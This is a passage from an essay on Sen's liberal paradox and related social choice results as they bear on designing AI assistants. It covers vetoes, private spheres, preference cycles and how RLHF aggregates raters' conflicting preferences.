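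Sen's theorem rules out only one of the four designs, the one that combines the duty rule with a private exemption. It does so only if the exemption covers at least two people and the AI must settle on an outcome whatever people prefer. Dropping the duty rule restores consistency in the book example, but the men then miss an outcome they both prefer. The two designs without an exemption are consistent for all preferences. They fail because one objector can block anybody's private choice, a problem that doesn't depend on Sen's theorem.

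### What social choice theory says about vetoes

The design with both rules and no exemption closely resembles what social choice theorists call the *Pareto-extension rule*, which ranks one state above another only when everyone prefers the first, and treats all other pairs as ties. This rule gives every person a veto, because the group never ranks one state above another over anyone's objection.

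Salles asked whether a right weaker than Sen's might be compatible with the Pareto principle. His version gives a person only a veto. If Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, the group may not rank "nobody reads" above "Lewd reads", but it may call them a tie. Salles and Zhang observe that the Pareto-extension rule gives everyone this veto over every pair of states, not just over private matters, and still produces no cycles.

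These vetoes give people less power than they appear to, because an AI has to do something when the group's ranking is a tie. Under the requirement rule, it leaves the default in place. If the default is that nobody reads the book, Lewd's veto prevents the group from ranking that state as better, but he still doesn't get the book. Prude's veto gets him what he wants. The two vetoes are formally identical, but only the person who likes the default benefits. The theorems about the Pareto-extension rule don't include a default, so they don't capture this inequality.

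Salles also stated the weaker right in terms of choices, and in that form it does not avoid the paradox. If Lewd prefers b to c, the group may choose c only if it also chooses b, which leaves the final selection open. In the book example, the Pareto principle excludes b because both men prefer a. The group can't choose c without b, so c is excluded too. Under Prude's right, it can't choose a without c, so a is also excluded and the group has no option it can choose.

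The conflict also returns if we take ties to mean that two states are equally good. Prude's right makes c at least as good as a, and Lewd's right makes b at least as good as c. If "at least as good as" is transitive, b is at least as good as a, but the Pareto principle ranks a above b. Salles and Zhang also describe an impossibility under the somewhat weaker assumption that if x ranks above y, y ties with z, and z ranks above w, then x must rank above w. An AI that follows the requirement rule should therefore treat disagreement as a reason not to act rather than as evidence that the options are equally good.

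A designer who dislikes vetoes can't easily get rid of them. Gibbard considered rules that meet Arrow's other conditions but allow ties to be intransitive, as the Pareto-extension rule does. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), he explains that every such rule creates what he calls a liberum veto oligarchy, after the power of a single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. The members of some group get their way when they all agree, and when they disagree, the result is a tie. If the rule treats everyone alike, the group has to include everyone, so each person has a veto. Gibbard calls this kind of system "vastly unsatisfactory" in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014).

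Blair and Pollak (1982) went further, allowing the group's strict preferences to be intransitive as long as they contain no cycle. They proved that if there are more options than people, somebody must still be able to veto a certain number of pairs. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some person can veto approaches 100 per cent. The options here are social states, which easily outnumber people. If each of 20 people has one yes-or-no matter to decide, there are more than a million states.

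These results assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. A points system violates that condition and can work without vetoes. Sen's theorem doesn't depend on the condition, so an AI that uses more information about rankings may avoid giving everyone a veto but still face the conflict between rights and unanimity.

### Weaker vetoes

A designer could require any level of consent between a private exemption, where Ruth needs nobody's consent to read, and the requirement rule, where she needs everyone's. *Rights and Consent* (Ju 2004) studies rights that a person may exercise only with enough consent from others, and treats Sen's decisive rights as one example.

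Suppose Ruth needs the consent of 99 per cent of the 10,000 people in the earlier example. On average only ten would object, and it would take more than 100 to stop her, so she would almost always get her novel. But if the book offended 2 per cent of people, about 200 would object and she would not get it. A threshold like this protects private choices that hardly anyone minds, but it fails people with unpopular tastes, who most need the protection.

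Another possibility is to give everyone a limited power to block outcomes. Under the proportional veto principle, which Kondratev and Ianovski describe in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, a group with x per cent of the voters should be able to block roughly x per cent of the outcomes. One person in 10,000 could then block about one outcome in 10,000, which is far too few for Carl to keep Ruth from reading her novel. If the list of outcomes contains every combination of private choices, she reads it in half of them, and Carl would have to block all of those. He would need about half the town to help him. This rule protects Ruth from an eccentric neighbour but not from widespread disapproval, and majority voting has the same weakness.

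### When doing nothing denies liberty

How much harm a veto does depends on what people can do without the AI. If Lewd has a copy of the book on his shelf and can fetch it himself, he reads it by default, and Prude's objection only prevents the AI from helping him. But if Lewd can't leave his bed and needs the AI to bring him the book and turn the pages, Prude's objection prevents him from reading it.

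Under the same program, Lewd therefore has a private exemption in practice only if he can walk to the shelf. Under the duty rule, the AI must act on every preference the two men share, so if both can handle the book themselves, the cycle appears even though nobody wrote an exemption into the program. Lewd picks up the book, the AI hands it to Prude, and Prude puts it down. The AI could keep the book open in front of Prude by force, but Prude objects to that, so the requirement rule forbids it.

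Whether the AI denies the bedridden Lewd any liberty by declining to help him depends on what liberty means. Someone who understands it as freedom from interference can say that the AI has taken nothing from him, just as we don't normally accuse a neighbour of censorship because he won't fetch us a novel. But Sen's condition concerns which state comes about, regardless of who brings it about, so Lewd is not decisive over his own reading if Prude's preference can keep the book from him.

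Even on the view that only interference counts, the neighbour is a poor comparison when the AI is the only source of help. A librarian who refuses to lend a book because another reader objects does little harm if there is a bookshop next door, but her refusal works much like a ban if hers is the only collection within reach. The case against the AI is stronger if its own success drove out the other sources of help. As people depend on an AI for more of what they do, the requirement rule gives their neighbours power over more of their lives, even though the rule stays the same.

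That power exists even if nobody uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if she can do what she likes only because someone with power over her happens to allow it. Ruth would be in that position if she depended on the AI for her books and Carl had a veto, however easy-going he was. With a private exemption, she would no longer depend on his goodwill, but the designer would still face Sen's problem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* formalises this kind of freedom, finds it very similar to Sen's minimal liberty, and shows that it conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. A designer who exempts private matters for Pettit's reason must therefore also limit the AI's duty to act on unanimous preferences, unless some combinations of preferences can be ruled out.

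## What counts as a person's private choice

Exempting private choices from the need for everyone's agreement works only if the AI can tell which choices are private. Under Sen's test, a choice is private if the two social states differ only in a feature personal to one individual. His example of the pink walls includes the condition "given other things in the society", so Ana's right to choose the colour of her walls doesn't apply if the two states also differ in heating.

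One everyday right covers many such pairs. If the heating can be at 18 or 21 degrees and Ben's walls can be white or green, Ana's choice between white and blue comes up in four settings. With 20 other yes-or-no features, it would come up in more than a million. Geist points out that minimal liberty doesn't require a say over all of these pairs. Ana could have one protected pair and be free to choose blue only when the heating is at 18 and Ben's walls are white. That falls well short of a right to choose the colour of her walls, so a private exemption worth having must cover far more pairs than Sen's theorem requires.

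Blue ranks higher "for society" even though everyone except Ana prefers white, which may sound odd. *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020), an essay on the popular science site Mapping Ignorance, suggests a more natural reading, that society has agreed to settle some questions collectively and to leave others to the person concerned.

An exemption for private choices has nothing to protect when no two options differ only in one person's private affairs. Geist gives the example of a choice between war against one country, war against another, and no war.

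### Disputes about what is personal

Sen's theorem holds whichever matters we count as personal. The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected that his condition did not capture the correct notion of liberalism. In his 1971 reply, Sen noted that they had not questioned the theorem's validity, and admitted he had feared disputes over definitions. An AI's designer can't set those disputes aside, because she has to specify whose permission the AI needs.

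Geist lists marijuana, homosexuality and pornography as cases where people may reject the idea of a "personal" affair. Some people consider such conduct private, while others think it concerns the whole community. What counts as private also changes over time. In England, sex between men in private was a crime until 1967, three years before Sen published his theorem.

Some of these disputes are partly about facts. Prude may want to keep the book from Lewd because he worries about how Lewd will behave after reading it. A social state is a full description of a situation, so it should include how Lewd later treats other people. If Prude is right to worry, "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ for those people as well as for Lewd. But by this standard, hardly any two states differ only in one person's affairs. Ana may buy the last tin of blue paint in the shop, and a person who sleeps on his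 back may keep others awake by snoring. To give anyone a private sphere, the designer has to decide which consequences are too small or remote to count.

Carl's distress is also a consequence of Ruth reading the novel, if he knows about it. If we count his distress as a feature of his life, the state in which she reads it and the state in which she doesn't no longer differ only in Ruth's affairs, and she loses her protection. Sen's test therefore protects her only if we have already decided that offence doesn't count.

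The test is also too narrow, because many of the liberties people value most involve someone else. Mapping Ignorance retells an example of Gibbard's in which Alice has the right to choose between marrying Charlie and staying single. This looks like Alice's own decision only because Charlie is happy either way. Whether they marry is as much a part of his life as of hers. To cover marriage, friendship or shared worship, an exemption must protect the choices people make together by consent. Sen's test, taken literally, doesn't protect those choices.

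### Two bedrooms and two colours

Suppose everyone agrees that the colour of a person's bedroom walls is personal. Gibbard showed in 1974 that people's rights over such matters can still conflict with one another, even without assuming the Pareto principle.

Ana and Ben can each have white or blue walls. This time Ana wants her room to match Ben's, while Ben wants his to be different from hers. Using the rankings that Geist gives for this situation, they order the four states like this, from best to worst:

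| Ana | Ben |
|---|---|
| both white | hers blue, his white |
| both blue | hers white, his blue |
| hers blue, his white | both white |
| hers white, his blue | both blue |

Each of them is decisive whenever only his or her own colour changes. Start with both rooms white and follow the rights round:

1. Ben prefers blue walls for himself, so "hers white, his blue" ranks above "both white".
2. Ana then prefers blue too, so "both blue" ranks above "hers white, his blue".
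3. Ben now prefers white, so "hers blue, his white" ranks above "both blue".
4. Ana prefers white again, so "both white" ranks above "hers blue, his white".

The ranking is a cycle, and whatever colors the rooms are, one of the two people wants to repaint. They share some preferences, such as preferring two white rooms to two blue ones, but no step in the cycle depends on these.

Sen needed the Pareto principle because he gave each person only one protected pair. Gibbard's cycle uses two pairs for each person, which together make up the right to choose your own colour whatever colour the other person has. People ordinarily understand the right this way, so Gibbard's stronger assumption is hard to reject.

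Dropping the duty rule is therefore not always enough for an AI. In the book example, an AI with a private exemption and no duty to act on shared preferences could let Lewd keep reading. In the flat, the same AI would keep repainting indefinitely. It could refuse all requests after the tenth coat, but then it would deny either Ana or Ben a choice about their own walls. Which of them lost that choice would depend on when the AI stopped.

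Saari and Petron derive the same kind of cycle from a game in which neither player can settle on one move. With the payoffs they use, the stable strategy is for each player to toss a fair coin. Ana and Ben could each choose a colour this way, but one of them would still want to repaint afterwards.

If we drew both rankings at random from all possible rankings without ties, a cycle would form one time in eight. The true figure for bedrooms is probably much lower, because most people care more about their own walls than about matching a flatmate's. It may be higher for clothes, because fashion consists largely of some people copying and others trying not to be copied.

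Some theorists respond by protecting only preferences that don't depend on what others choose. Others treat a right as an action a person may take rather than as power over the result. Still others keep Sen's kind of right but withdraw it when exercising it hurts somebody else.

### When a choice hurts someone else

Saari and Petron's remedy for Sen's circles is a response of this kind. It suspends a person's right to choose between two states when someone else prefers the one she rejects and ranks at least one other state between the two. They call the effect of such a choice a *strong negative externality* (an externality is an effect on other people).

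The proposal breaks the cycle in the flat example, but it treats the flatmates unequally. Ben objects strongly to both of Ana's choices, because each time he ranks another state between the two she is choosing from. Ana objects strongly when Ben paints his white room blue to avoid matching hers. But she ranks "both blue" immediately above "hers blue, his white", so when both rooms are blue, he may paint his white. Ana therefore has no say over her walls, while Ben has a say over his in one case. Nothing suggests that her walls matter less to her than his do to him. If Ben ranked his two least favourite states the other way round, Ana would get one of her choices back.

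The proposal also removes more rights than necessary. Reversing one step is enough to break a cycle, but Saari and Petron show that at least two steps in each cycle impose a strong externality on somebody. They suggest that a refined version could compare how many people each choice hurts and reverse only one.

They claim that their restriction prevents cycles however we assign the rights, which isn't quite true. Suppose three people rank three states as follows:

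- Person 1: a, b, c
- Person 2: c, a, b
- Person 3: b, c, a

If each person decides how the group ranks her own best and worst states, the group can end up in a cycle, ranking a above c, c above b, and b above a. This can happen even when nobody who disagrees with another person's choice ranks a third state between the two options. The published proof does not account for people who disagree with more than one step of a cycle.

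The restriction does work for private matters. Anyone who supports two steps of a cycle must object strongly to some other step. If a cycle consists only of private choices, each person involved has to change her own feature and later change it back, so she supports at least two steps. If a cycle includes a unanimous preference, anyone who exercises a right in it supports that step as well as her own.

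### Cycles as signs of harm

Saari and Petron read cycles as signs that people hurt one another. They therefore think that discussions of Sen's theorem, which had concentrated on the person with the right, may do better to concentrate on the people her choice hurts. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that there is "a circle around every human being" which no government should overstep. Saari and Petron take that circle to exclude acts that create victims.

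One of their examples is loud music. Many towns limit the noise a person may make in public, but the authorities step in only if somebody complains. Complaining takes some trouble, so the people who do it are likely to be those who mind most. If people could object to an AI's plans with a single word, those who mind only a little would be more likely to object too. The designer could charge a fee for each objection, but then the rich would find it easier to object than the poor.

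The example also makes the restriction look more attractive than it is, because loud music keeps people awake whether or not they like it. A ranking of states doesn't show whether a neighbour has lost a night's sleep or is disgusted by the thought of Ruth's novel. Under Saari and Petron's rule, Carl's disgust counts as a strong externality as soon as he ranks any other state between the two, so the rule treats offence as harm without anyone having argued for it.

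Another of their examples is shirt colour. The colour of your shirt is normally your own business, but in some large cities certain colours show support for a gang, and a rival's reaction can be lethal. An AI ought to warn someone who asked for such a shirt. But the harm comes from the people who would attack the wearer. If their reaction counted against the wearer's right, control over clothes would pass to whoever was most willing to use violence, and anyone who wanted a veto would have a reason to threaten it.

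Cycles are not reliable evidence of harm either. Ana and Ben's walls produce a cycle with hardly any harm. There can also be harm without a cycle, as Saari and Petron show with the example of smoking in restaurants in the 1980s. At first non-smokers had no power to retaliate, so there was no cycle, although the smoke was no less unpleasant than it was later. The cycle appeared only when non-smokers gained enough power to fight back through claims, counterclaims and debates over legislation.

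They also claim that everyone suffers strongly in every cycle, but this isn't true. Add a third person to the book example who would most like Prude to read the book, then nobody, then Lewd. The cycle remains, because all three people prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. The third person dislikes both men's private choices but doesn't suffer strongly from either, because this person ranks no state between the two options in each choice.

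Saari and Petron argue more generally that some limit on rights is unavoidable. People can act without restriction only if the consequences of one person's act don't constrain anyone else's. In their example, one person chooses x, with the consequence x², and another chooses y, with the consequence y³. Each is free to choose any number until we require that the two consequences add up to no more than 1. If the first person then chooses 0.8, she uses up 0.64, and the second can't choose a number above about 0.71. Requiring a social ranking without cycles ties people's choices together in the same way. This argument supports some coordination, but it doesn't establish whose choice should be restricted, so it doesn't show that offended neighbours should get their way.

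The coordination need not come from a law. Saari and Petron suggest that if people deal with one another repeatedly, those who suffer from a choice can retaliate over something else, and that the prospect of this may encourage restraint. Whether it does depends on how much people care about the future and about the matters at stake. Carl could also retaliate, by playing the trumpet every time Ruth opens her novel.

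### Changes that affect nobody else

A more modest approach forbids society to react in certain ways, without giving anyone the final say over anything. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2020) study a principle, inspired by Mill, that society should not penalise a person after a change in her situation that does not affect others.

Suppose an AI chooses between building a library and a swimming pool by adding up the benefits to everyone. The library is worth 3 units to Ruth and 4 to everyone else together, while the pool is worth 1 to Ruth and 5 to everyone else. The library wins by 7 to 6. Then Ruth starts getting headaches when she reads, so the library is worth only 1.5 to her. She still prefers it to the pool, and nothing has changed for anybody else. But the library's total is now 5.5 and the pool's is still 6, so the AI builds the pool. Because of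 her headaches, Ruth can no longer read comfortably and also loses the library.

The principle forbids the AI from turning against Ruth because of something that concerned only her. Someone who believes in adding up benefits will object that the library really is less valuable now and that ignoring this would be unfair to the swimmers, but the principle rules out that objection.

Mariotti and Veneziani prove that any social decision rule that satisfies both unanimity and a general form of the non-interference principle must be dictatorial. This holds even though the principle seems to demand much less than Sen did, since it doesn't make Ruth decisive over any pair of states. A dictatorship satisfies the principle because, if the AI always copies one person's ranking, a change that affects only Ruth can't turn the AI against her unless she is that person, and in that case her own preference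 still decides.

A designer can't avoid Sen's conflict by replacing private decisions with a general ban on penalties. She could try a ban that covers only some kinds of change, but she would need a reason for choosing those kinds.

Offence also causes trouble here, because the designer has to decide whether it counts as affecting someone. If Carl's disgust means that Ruth's reading affects him, the principle doesn't protect her reading. The more kinds of offence the designer counts as effects, the fewer changes the principle covers, and it may become easy to satisfy only because it no longer protects anybody. If the designer excludes offence, the principle protects a good deal, but she has to give up unanimity, give up the principle's full generality, or accept a dictator.

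### Seeing the same option differently

The proposals so far assume that people agree on what the options are and how they differ. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, drops that assumption. In his model, each person has a perspective as well as a ranking, and people with different perspectives can perceive the same social state differently. Everyone may accept that society should protect each person's private sphere and still disagree about who has which rights.

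Suppose Ruth wants the AI to publish her memoir of her marriage. She sees the states with and without publication as differing in what she says about her own life. Her former husband sees a difference in how many strangers know about his illness. Each can sincerely call the matter private. If the AI lets each person's own perspective determine that person's rights, both are decisive over the same two states, and they want opposite things. This is the first and simplest case in Sen's proof. Here it arises from two ordinary ideas of privacy, though it seemed to have little to do with privacy when everyone described the states in the same way.

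Chung's results imply that as perspectives become more diverse, it can quickly become impossible to find a social choice consistent with everyone's rights. According to Mapping Ignorance, there had been some hope that taking differences in perspective into account would instead make Sen's paradox less severe.

A related paper, *Diversity and rights*, is more optimistic, concluding that if we define rights properly, we can probably resolve such disagreements consistently and achieve cooperation instead of conflict. In the case of the memoir, a better definition might let Ruth publish her account of the marriage and let her former husband keep his medical history out of it. Each would have to accept a limit that neither would have chosen alone. If the memoir were about nursing him through the illness, it would be harder to separate her story from his medical history.

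Differences in perspective also weaken the usual reply to Carl, that he is merely offended. He may believe that an obscene book defiles the building he lives in. He would then see himself as defending his home, and have no interest in how Ruth spends her evenings. An AI that disregards his objection as mere offence accepts Ruth's description of the two states and rejects his.

There is still a reason to prefer Ruth's understanding of the home. Every resident can control the books in their own flat, so Carl can keep such novels out of his. But if each resident controlled the books in the whole building, their rights would conflict as soon as two of them disagreed. Carl could accept this and still think he has lost something, because the arrangement protects the home as Ruth understands it.

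## Sen's theorem applied to training on human feedback

Millions of people who disagree with one another use the same chatbots, so developers already have to decide whose preferences count. They usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs higher scores.

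*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) is the most direct application of Sen's theorem to AI alignment so far. Mishra asked whether raters who fairly represent a model's users could train the model democratically. In his set-up, each rater ranks possible exchanges with the model, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

The choice of voting rule can change which output wins. In Mishra's example, 45 per cent of raters rank output A first, 30 per cent rank B first and 25 per cent rank C first. A wins if only first choices count, but B wins if the rule drops C and counts its supporters' second choice, which is B. Mishra used Arrow's theorem to argue that no voting rule is uniquely right, and he wanted developers to publish the one they use.

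Mishra then applied Sen's theorem to choices between AI outputs. Each person is decisive over a protected domain, a set of output pairs that differ only in features private to that person. His example of a private preference is a student's wish that a classroom chatbot not use language she considers racist.

Mishra concluded that any model trained on democratic feedback "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". He advised developers to align each model to a particular task or group of users. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a model's actual users may not have preferences that produce a cycle.

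### Three statements about a party

Mishra adapted Sen's story of the book to two raters, A and B, and three statements about a political party:

- Output 1: The party is fascist.
- Output 2: The party is not fascist.
- Output 3: The party has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

A is strongly against the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias. B is happy to assert that the party is not fascist. They rank the outputs like this:

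| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the October 2023 version of the paper, B decides between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. B prefers 3 to 1 and 2 to 3, which gives the order 2, 3, 1. This doesn't lead to an inconsistency, although Mishra claimed it does. The raters share only the preference for 3 over 1, and the order respects it. The order is B's own ranking, and copying one person's ranking never violates the Pareto principle.

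The example also gives rights to only one person, but the theorem requires at least two people to have them. Mishra may have meant A to decide between 1 and 3, since his reason for protecting that choice is that nobody should force A to reveal a preference. But A also prefers 3 to 1, so the result would be the same.

A's ranking matches Prude's if Output 3 stands for nobody reading the book, Output 1 for Prude reading it, and Output 2 for Lewd reading it. B's ranking would have to be 1, 2, 3 to match Lewd's. That ranking would produce the cycle, but it would also mean that B, who denies that the party is fascist, would most like the model to say that it is.

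We can also keep Mishra's rankings and change the rights, so that A decides between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3. Both raters prefer 3 to 1, A's right puts 1 above 2, and B's right puts 2 above 3, so the ranking is a cycle. The mathematics now works, but the interpretation fails because whether a public chatbot calls a party fascist is hardly a private matter for A.

### Two users with their own settings

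A better example needs choices that belong to the people who make them. Suppose Nora and Theo are married and vote for different parties. Each has an assistant that summarises the news every morning and can be set to cover both parties or only the user's own. Each would rather hear only about their own party, but cares more that the other hears about both, because they have to talk to each other at breakfast.

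| State | Nora's news covers | Theo's news covers |
|---|---|---|
| p | both parties | both parties |
| q | her party | his party |
| r | her party | both parties |
| s | both parties | his party |

From best to worst, Nora ranks the states r, p, q, s, and Theo ranks them s, p, q, r. Each is decisive over any two states that differ only in his or her own setting. This produces a cycle:

1. Both prefer p to q, so p ranks above q.
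2. States q and r differ only in Theo's setting, and he prefers q, so q ranks above r.
3. States r and p differ only in Nora's setting, and she prefers r, so r ranks above p.

State s doesn't resolve the conflict either, because it differs from q only in Nora's setting and she prefers q. So no arrangement lets a developer respect both settings and also act on what the couple agree about.

Ordinary RLHF would not reveal this conflict. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so nobody asks Nora what she thinks of Theo's news. But people have views about how an AI should treat others. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds preferences that an AI should never do something, or should do it only on request, and argues that comparisons between two answers lose such conditions. For example, someone who thinks an AI should never swear objects to what other people's assistants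 do, while someone who wants it to swear only on request leaves the choice to each user. Both might pick the same polite answer in a comparison, although only the first has a meddlesome preference.

### One answer for everybody

The deeper problem with Mishra's example is that all users receive the same output. Sen's rights cover features private to one person, such as the colour of her walls. A model's answer to everybody is a shared good, more like the temperature in Ana and Ben's flat. Mishra wanted to protect A from having to reveal a political bias, but a chatbot's sentence doesn't reveal how an anonymous rater votes.

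His classroom example has the same difficulty if the students share one screen. One student doesn't want to see a racist word, while another wants the chatbot to quote a novel accurately. If each were decisive over what appears on the screen, their rights would conflict even without the Pareto principle. If each student has a laptop, both can have what they want. Sen's problem could then arise if they also cared about what appears on each other's laptops.

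*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) offers a way to describe the difference. Each person has a small world of her own, these combine to form the whole world, and a person's act may alter only her own part. The paper points out that the single book in Sen's example breaks this independence. Nora and Theo's settings are independent, since any combination is possible. When everybody gets the same answer, nobody has a separate part to control.

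Developers still have to choose the shared answer, and RLHF already contains a voting rule for this. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions RLHF ranks answers as the *Borda count* does, by how often a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative. With A and B as the only raters, Output 3 wins three of its four comparisons, Output 2 wins two and Output 1 wins one. The model would therefore learn to say that the party has a complicated agenda.

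That is typical of the Borda count, which favours compromises over answers that divide people. Critics complain that it rewards blandness. The count respects the raters' one shared preference and makes neither of them decisive, which seems right for a public answer but would be a poor way to choose Nora's news.

### When training ignores agreement

Mishra's argument relies on a conflict between private rights and the Pareto principle, but RLHF doesn't always satisfy that principle. The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. Real reward models have to score answers that weren't in their training data, so they rely on features that many answers share.

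As a crude example, suppose a reward model can score answers only by their length. Everybody prefers a 110-word answer to a 100-word one, because the shorter answer leaves out a warning. Everybody also prefers both to a rambling 500-word answer. The best fit to these comparisons gives shorter answers higher scores, because the two comparisons with the 500-word answer involve much larger differences in length. The reward model therefore scores the 100-word answer above the 110-word one, against everyone's preference.

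Halpern and colleagues describe a general theorem about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Under mild assumptions about how training penalises errors, there are always cases in which every rater prefers one answer but the trained model scores the other higher. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) has a positive result on the Pareto principle, but for an idealised setting in which the differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread uniformly across all possible directions. Real comparisons are unlikely to meet these conditions.

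A developer could therefore deny users any say over private matters and still fail to give them what they all want. Sen's theorem doesn't explain that failure. Better data or a more flexible reward model might reduce it, but no amount of data would remove the conflict between Nora and Theo.

### A model for each group or each person

Narrow alignment lets different people have different models. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) considered this option in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, without relying on Sen. Just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, people who disagree about an AI could have several. The paper cites Mishra only for applying Arrow's theorem.

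However, aligning a model to a group doesn't give the group's members private spheres. A person with unusual tastes can be in the minority within her own group, and Sen's cycle needs only two people, so it can arise even in a household. It can also arise between groups if each controls its own model and cares about the other's. Smaller groups help only if their members want more similar things or care less about each other's choices.

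*CommunityBench* (2026) treats each person as the intersection of several communities. It finds that a model trained on community data simulates people's answers more accurately than a model given their demographics in a prompt. This is some evidence that knowing a person's communities can help an AI guess what she wants, but she still needs a way to overrule the guess if it's wrong.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* for adapting models to individuals. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will suit the 60 per cent. Under the proposal, developers would personalise behaviour with mainly internal effects, such as style, tone and level of detail. Behaviour with external effects, such as factual accuracy and harm to third parties, would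 stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and would need safeguards.

This does assign private spheres in Sen's sense, because each user's preferences determine how her own assistant behaves within certain limits, whatever other users think. The proposal avoids Sen's contradiction as long as the developer has no duty to act on preferences that users share about one another's assistants. Nora and Theo would each hear only about their own party, and nobody would ask whether they both preferred something else.

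Gârbacea calls personalisation "a genuine Pareto improvement", because it serves people with minority tastes better without making the service worse for the majority. That is true if people care only about their own assistants, but not if they mind how other people's assistants talk. Nora and Theo, for example, are both worse off by their own rankings when personalised news replaces shared, balanced news.

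The proposal takes some account of this problem. It would keep exposing users to diverse viewpoints even when their assistants are personalised, and according to the proposal, many people would rather not live in a filter bubble. For the couple, this rule would produce the news that both prefer to the result of their separate choices. But it would override the setting that each of them would choose, giving up part of the private sphere to get the shared benefit.

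It is uncertain how much personalisation helps in practice. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over non-personalised models on one benchmark, but *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because other studies find that non-personalised models often do as well or better.

Personalisation also leaves a good deal shared. The personalised systems in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* learn from many users through a common representation, so what one user teaches the system can affect another's assistant. The safety limits, the treatment of facts and the decision about which settings to offer apply to everyone. Some institutions need a single system. Conitzer and colleagues observed that if the US federal government adopted two, it would be tantamount to splitting the country. They also warned that separate AIs with different goals could come into conflict. One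 unsolved problem listed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) is how to protect minority values without unstable personalisation or the manipulation of particular groups.

### Unanimity as a premise

Alignment researchers have more often used unanimity to justify adding up preferences than to ask what happens to rights. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual argument, which rests on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

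U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Ranking states by a sum of people's utilities with positive weights can't produce a cycle and respects every unanimous preference, so by Sen's theorem it can't guarantee two people a private choice each. If Nora and Theo have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their best to worst states, with equal weights, state p scores 4, r and s score 3, and q scores 2. The AI therefore chooses p and gives both of them balanced news, although either would change their own setting if allowed.

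Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected summed preferences as the goal of alignment. They wanted people to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, which they thought would be much easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes. One such standard could let copyright holders forbid a model from writing copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Their veto rests on a claim of ownership that others have reason to respect, whereas Carl objects to Ruth's novel because he dislikes it. Where people can't agree and a system has little effect on others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw no great loss in letting each party run its own. That is close to a private exemption, and it leaves open how to treat effects that consist only of somebody's disapproval.

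Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, warn that strict Pareto efficiency can preserve an unfair status quo, because a developer might refuse to improve a model for a minority if this made it slightly worse for the majority. The warning applies to the requirement rule, under which an AI acts only with everyone's agreement, rather than to the Pareto principle, which does not rank options when people disagree about them. They suggest welfare measures that give extra weight to people who are badly served. These would help the minority but would not make anyone decisive over their own affairs.

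### Leaving some comparisons open

An AI might avoid a cycle by declining to rank some options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, studied this approach for cycles in population ethics, which arise when comparing populations that differ in size and happiness. He proved that leaving one step of a cycle unranked is not enough if the remaining rankings are transitive.

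The same reasoning applies to Nora and Theo. If p ranks above q and q above r, then p ranks above r, and the AI can't treat Nora's choice between r and p as open. It therefore has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. It could keep the unanimous preference and leave both private choices open, or keep one person's right and leave the other two comparisons open. Eckersley listed several things an AI might do when a comparison is open, including doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, and thought none of them ideal. Doing nothing brings back the default and its advantage for whoever likes it.

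Under another proposal, the AI follows society's preferences where there is broad agreement and respects fundamental rights where there isn't. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, an undergraduate essay by aashishreddy, attributes this proposal to a chapter by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit in a 2024 handbook on AI governance. The essay objects that Mishra's use of Sen's theorem limits the plan. Mishra's own example fails, but the objection is sound if the rights include decisive ones like Nora's and Theo's.

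Giving agreement priority makes the plan consistent in the couple's case. Their shared preference rules out q, and either person's right then rules out p, which leaves r and s. In each of these, one of them hears only the news he or she wants, but the other has to listen to both parties because changing the setting would bring back q. Their rights are symmetrical, so the plan doesn't determine which of them gets to choose.

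## Restricting which preferences people may hold

Nora and Theo's conflict would disappear if neither cared what news the other heard in the morning, because they would no longer both prefer that both hear balanced news rather than partisan news. Sen's proof needs combinations of rankings like theirs, and his condition of unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle them. If nobody ever held such rankings, a rule could follow every unanimous preference and still leave private matters to the people concerned. How much this helps the designer of an AI depends on which rankings cause the conflict and how common they are.

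### Caring more about other people's choices than your own

The social choice theorist Julian Blau studied the case of two people with one protected pair each in 1975. He showed that a cycle can arise only if each person not only dislikes the other's private choice but also cares more about it than about their own.

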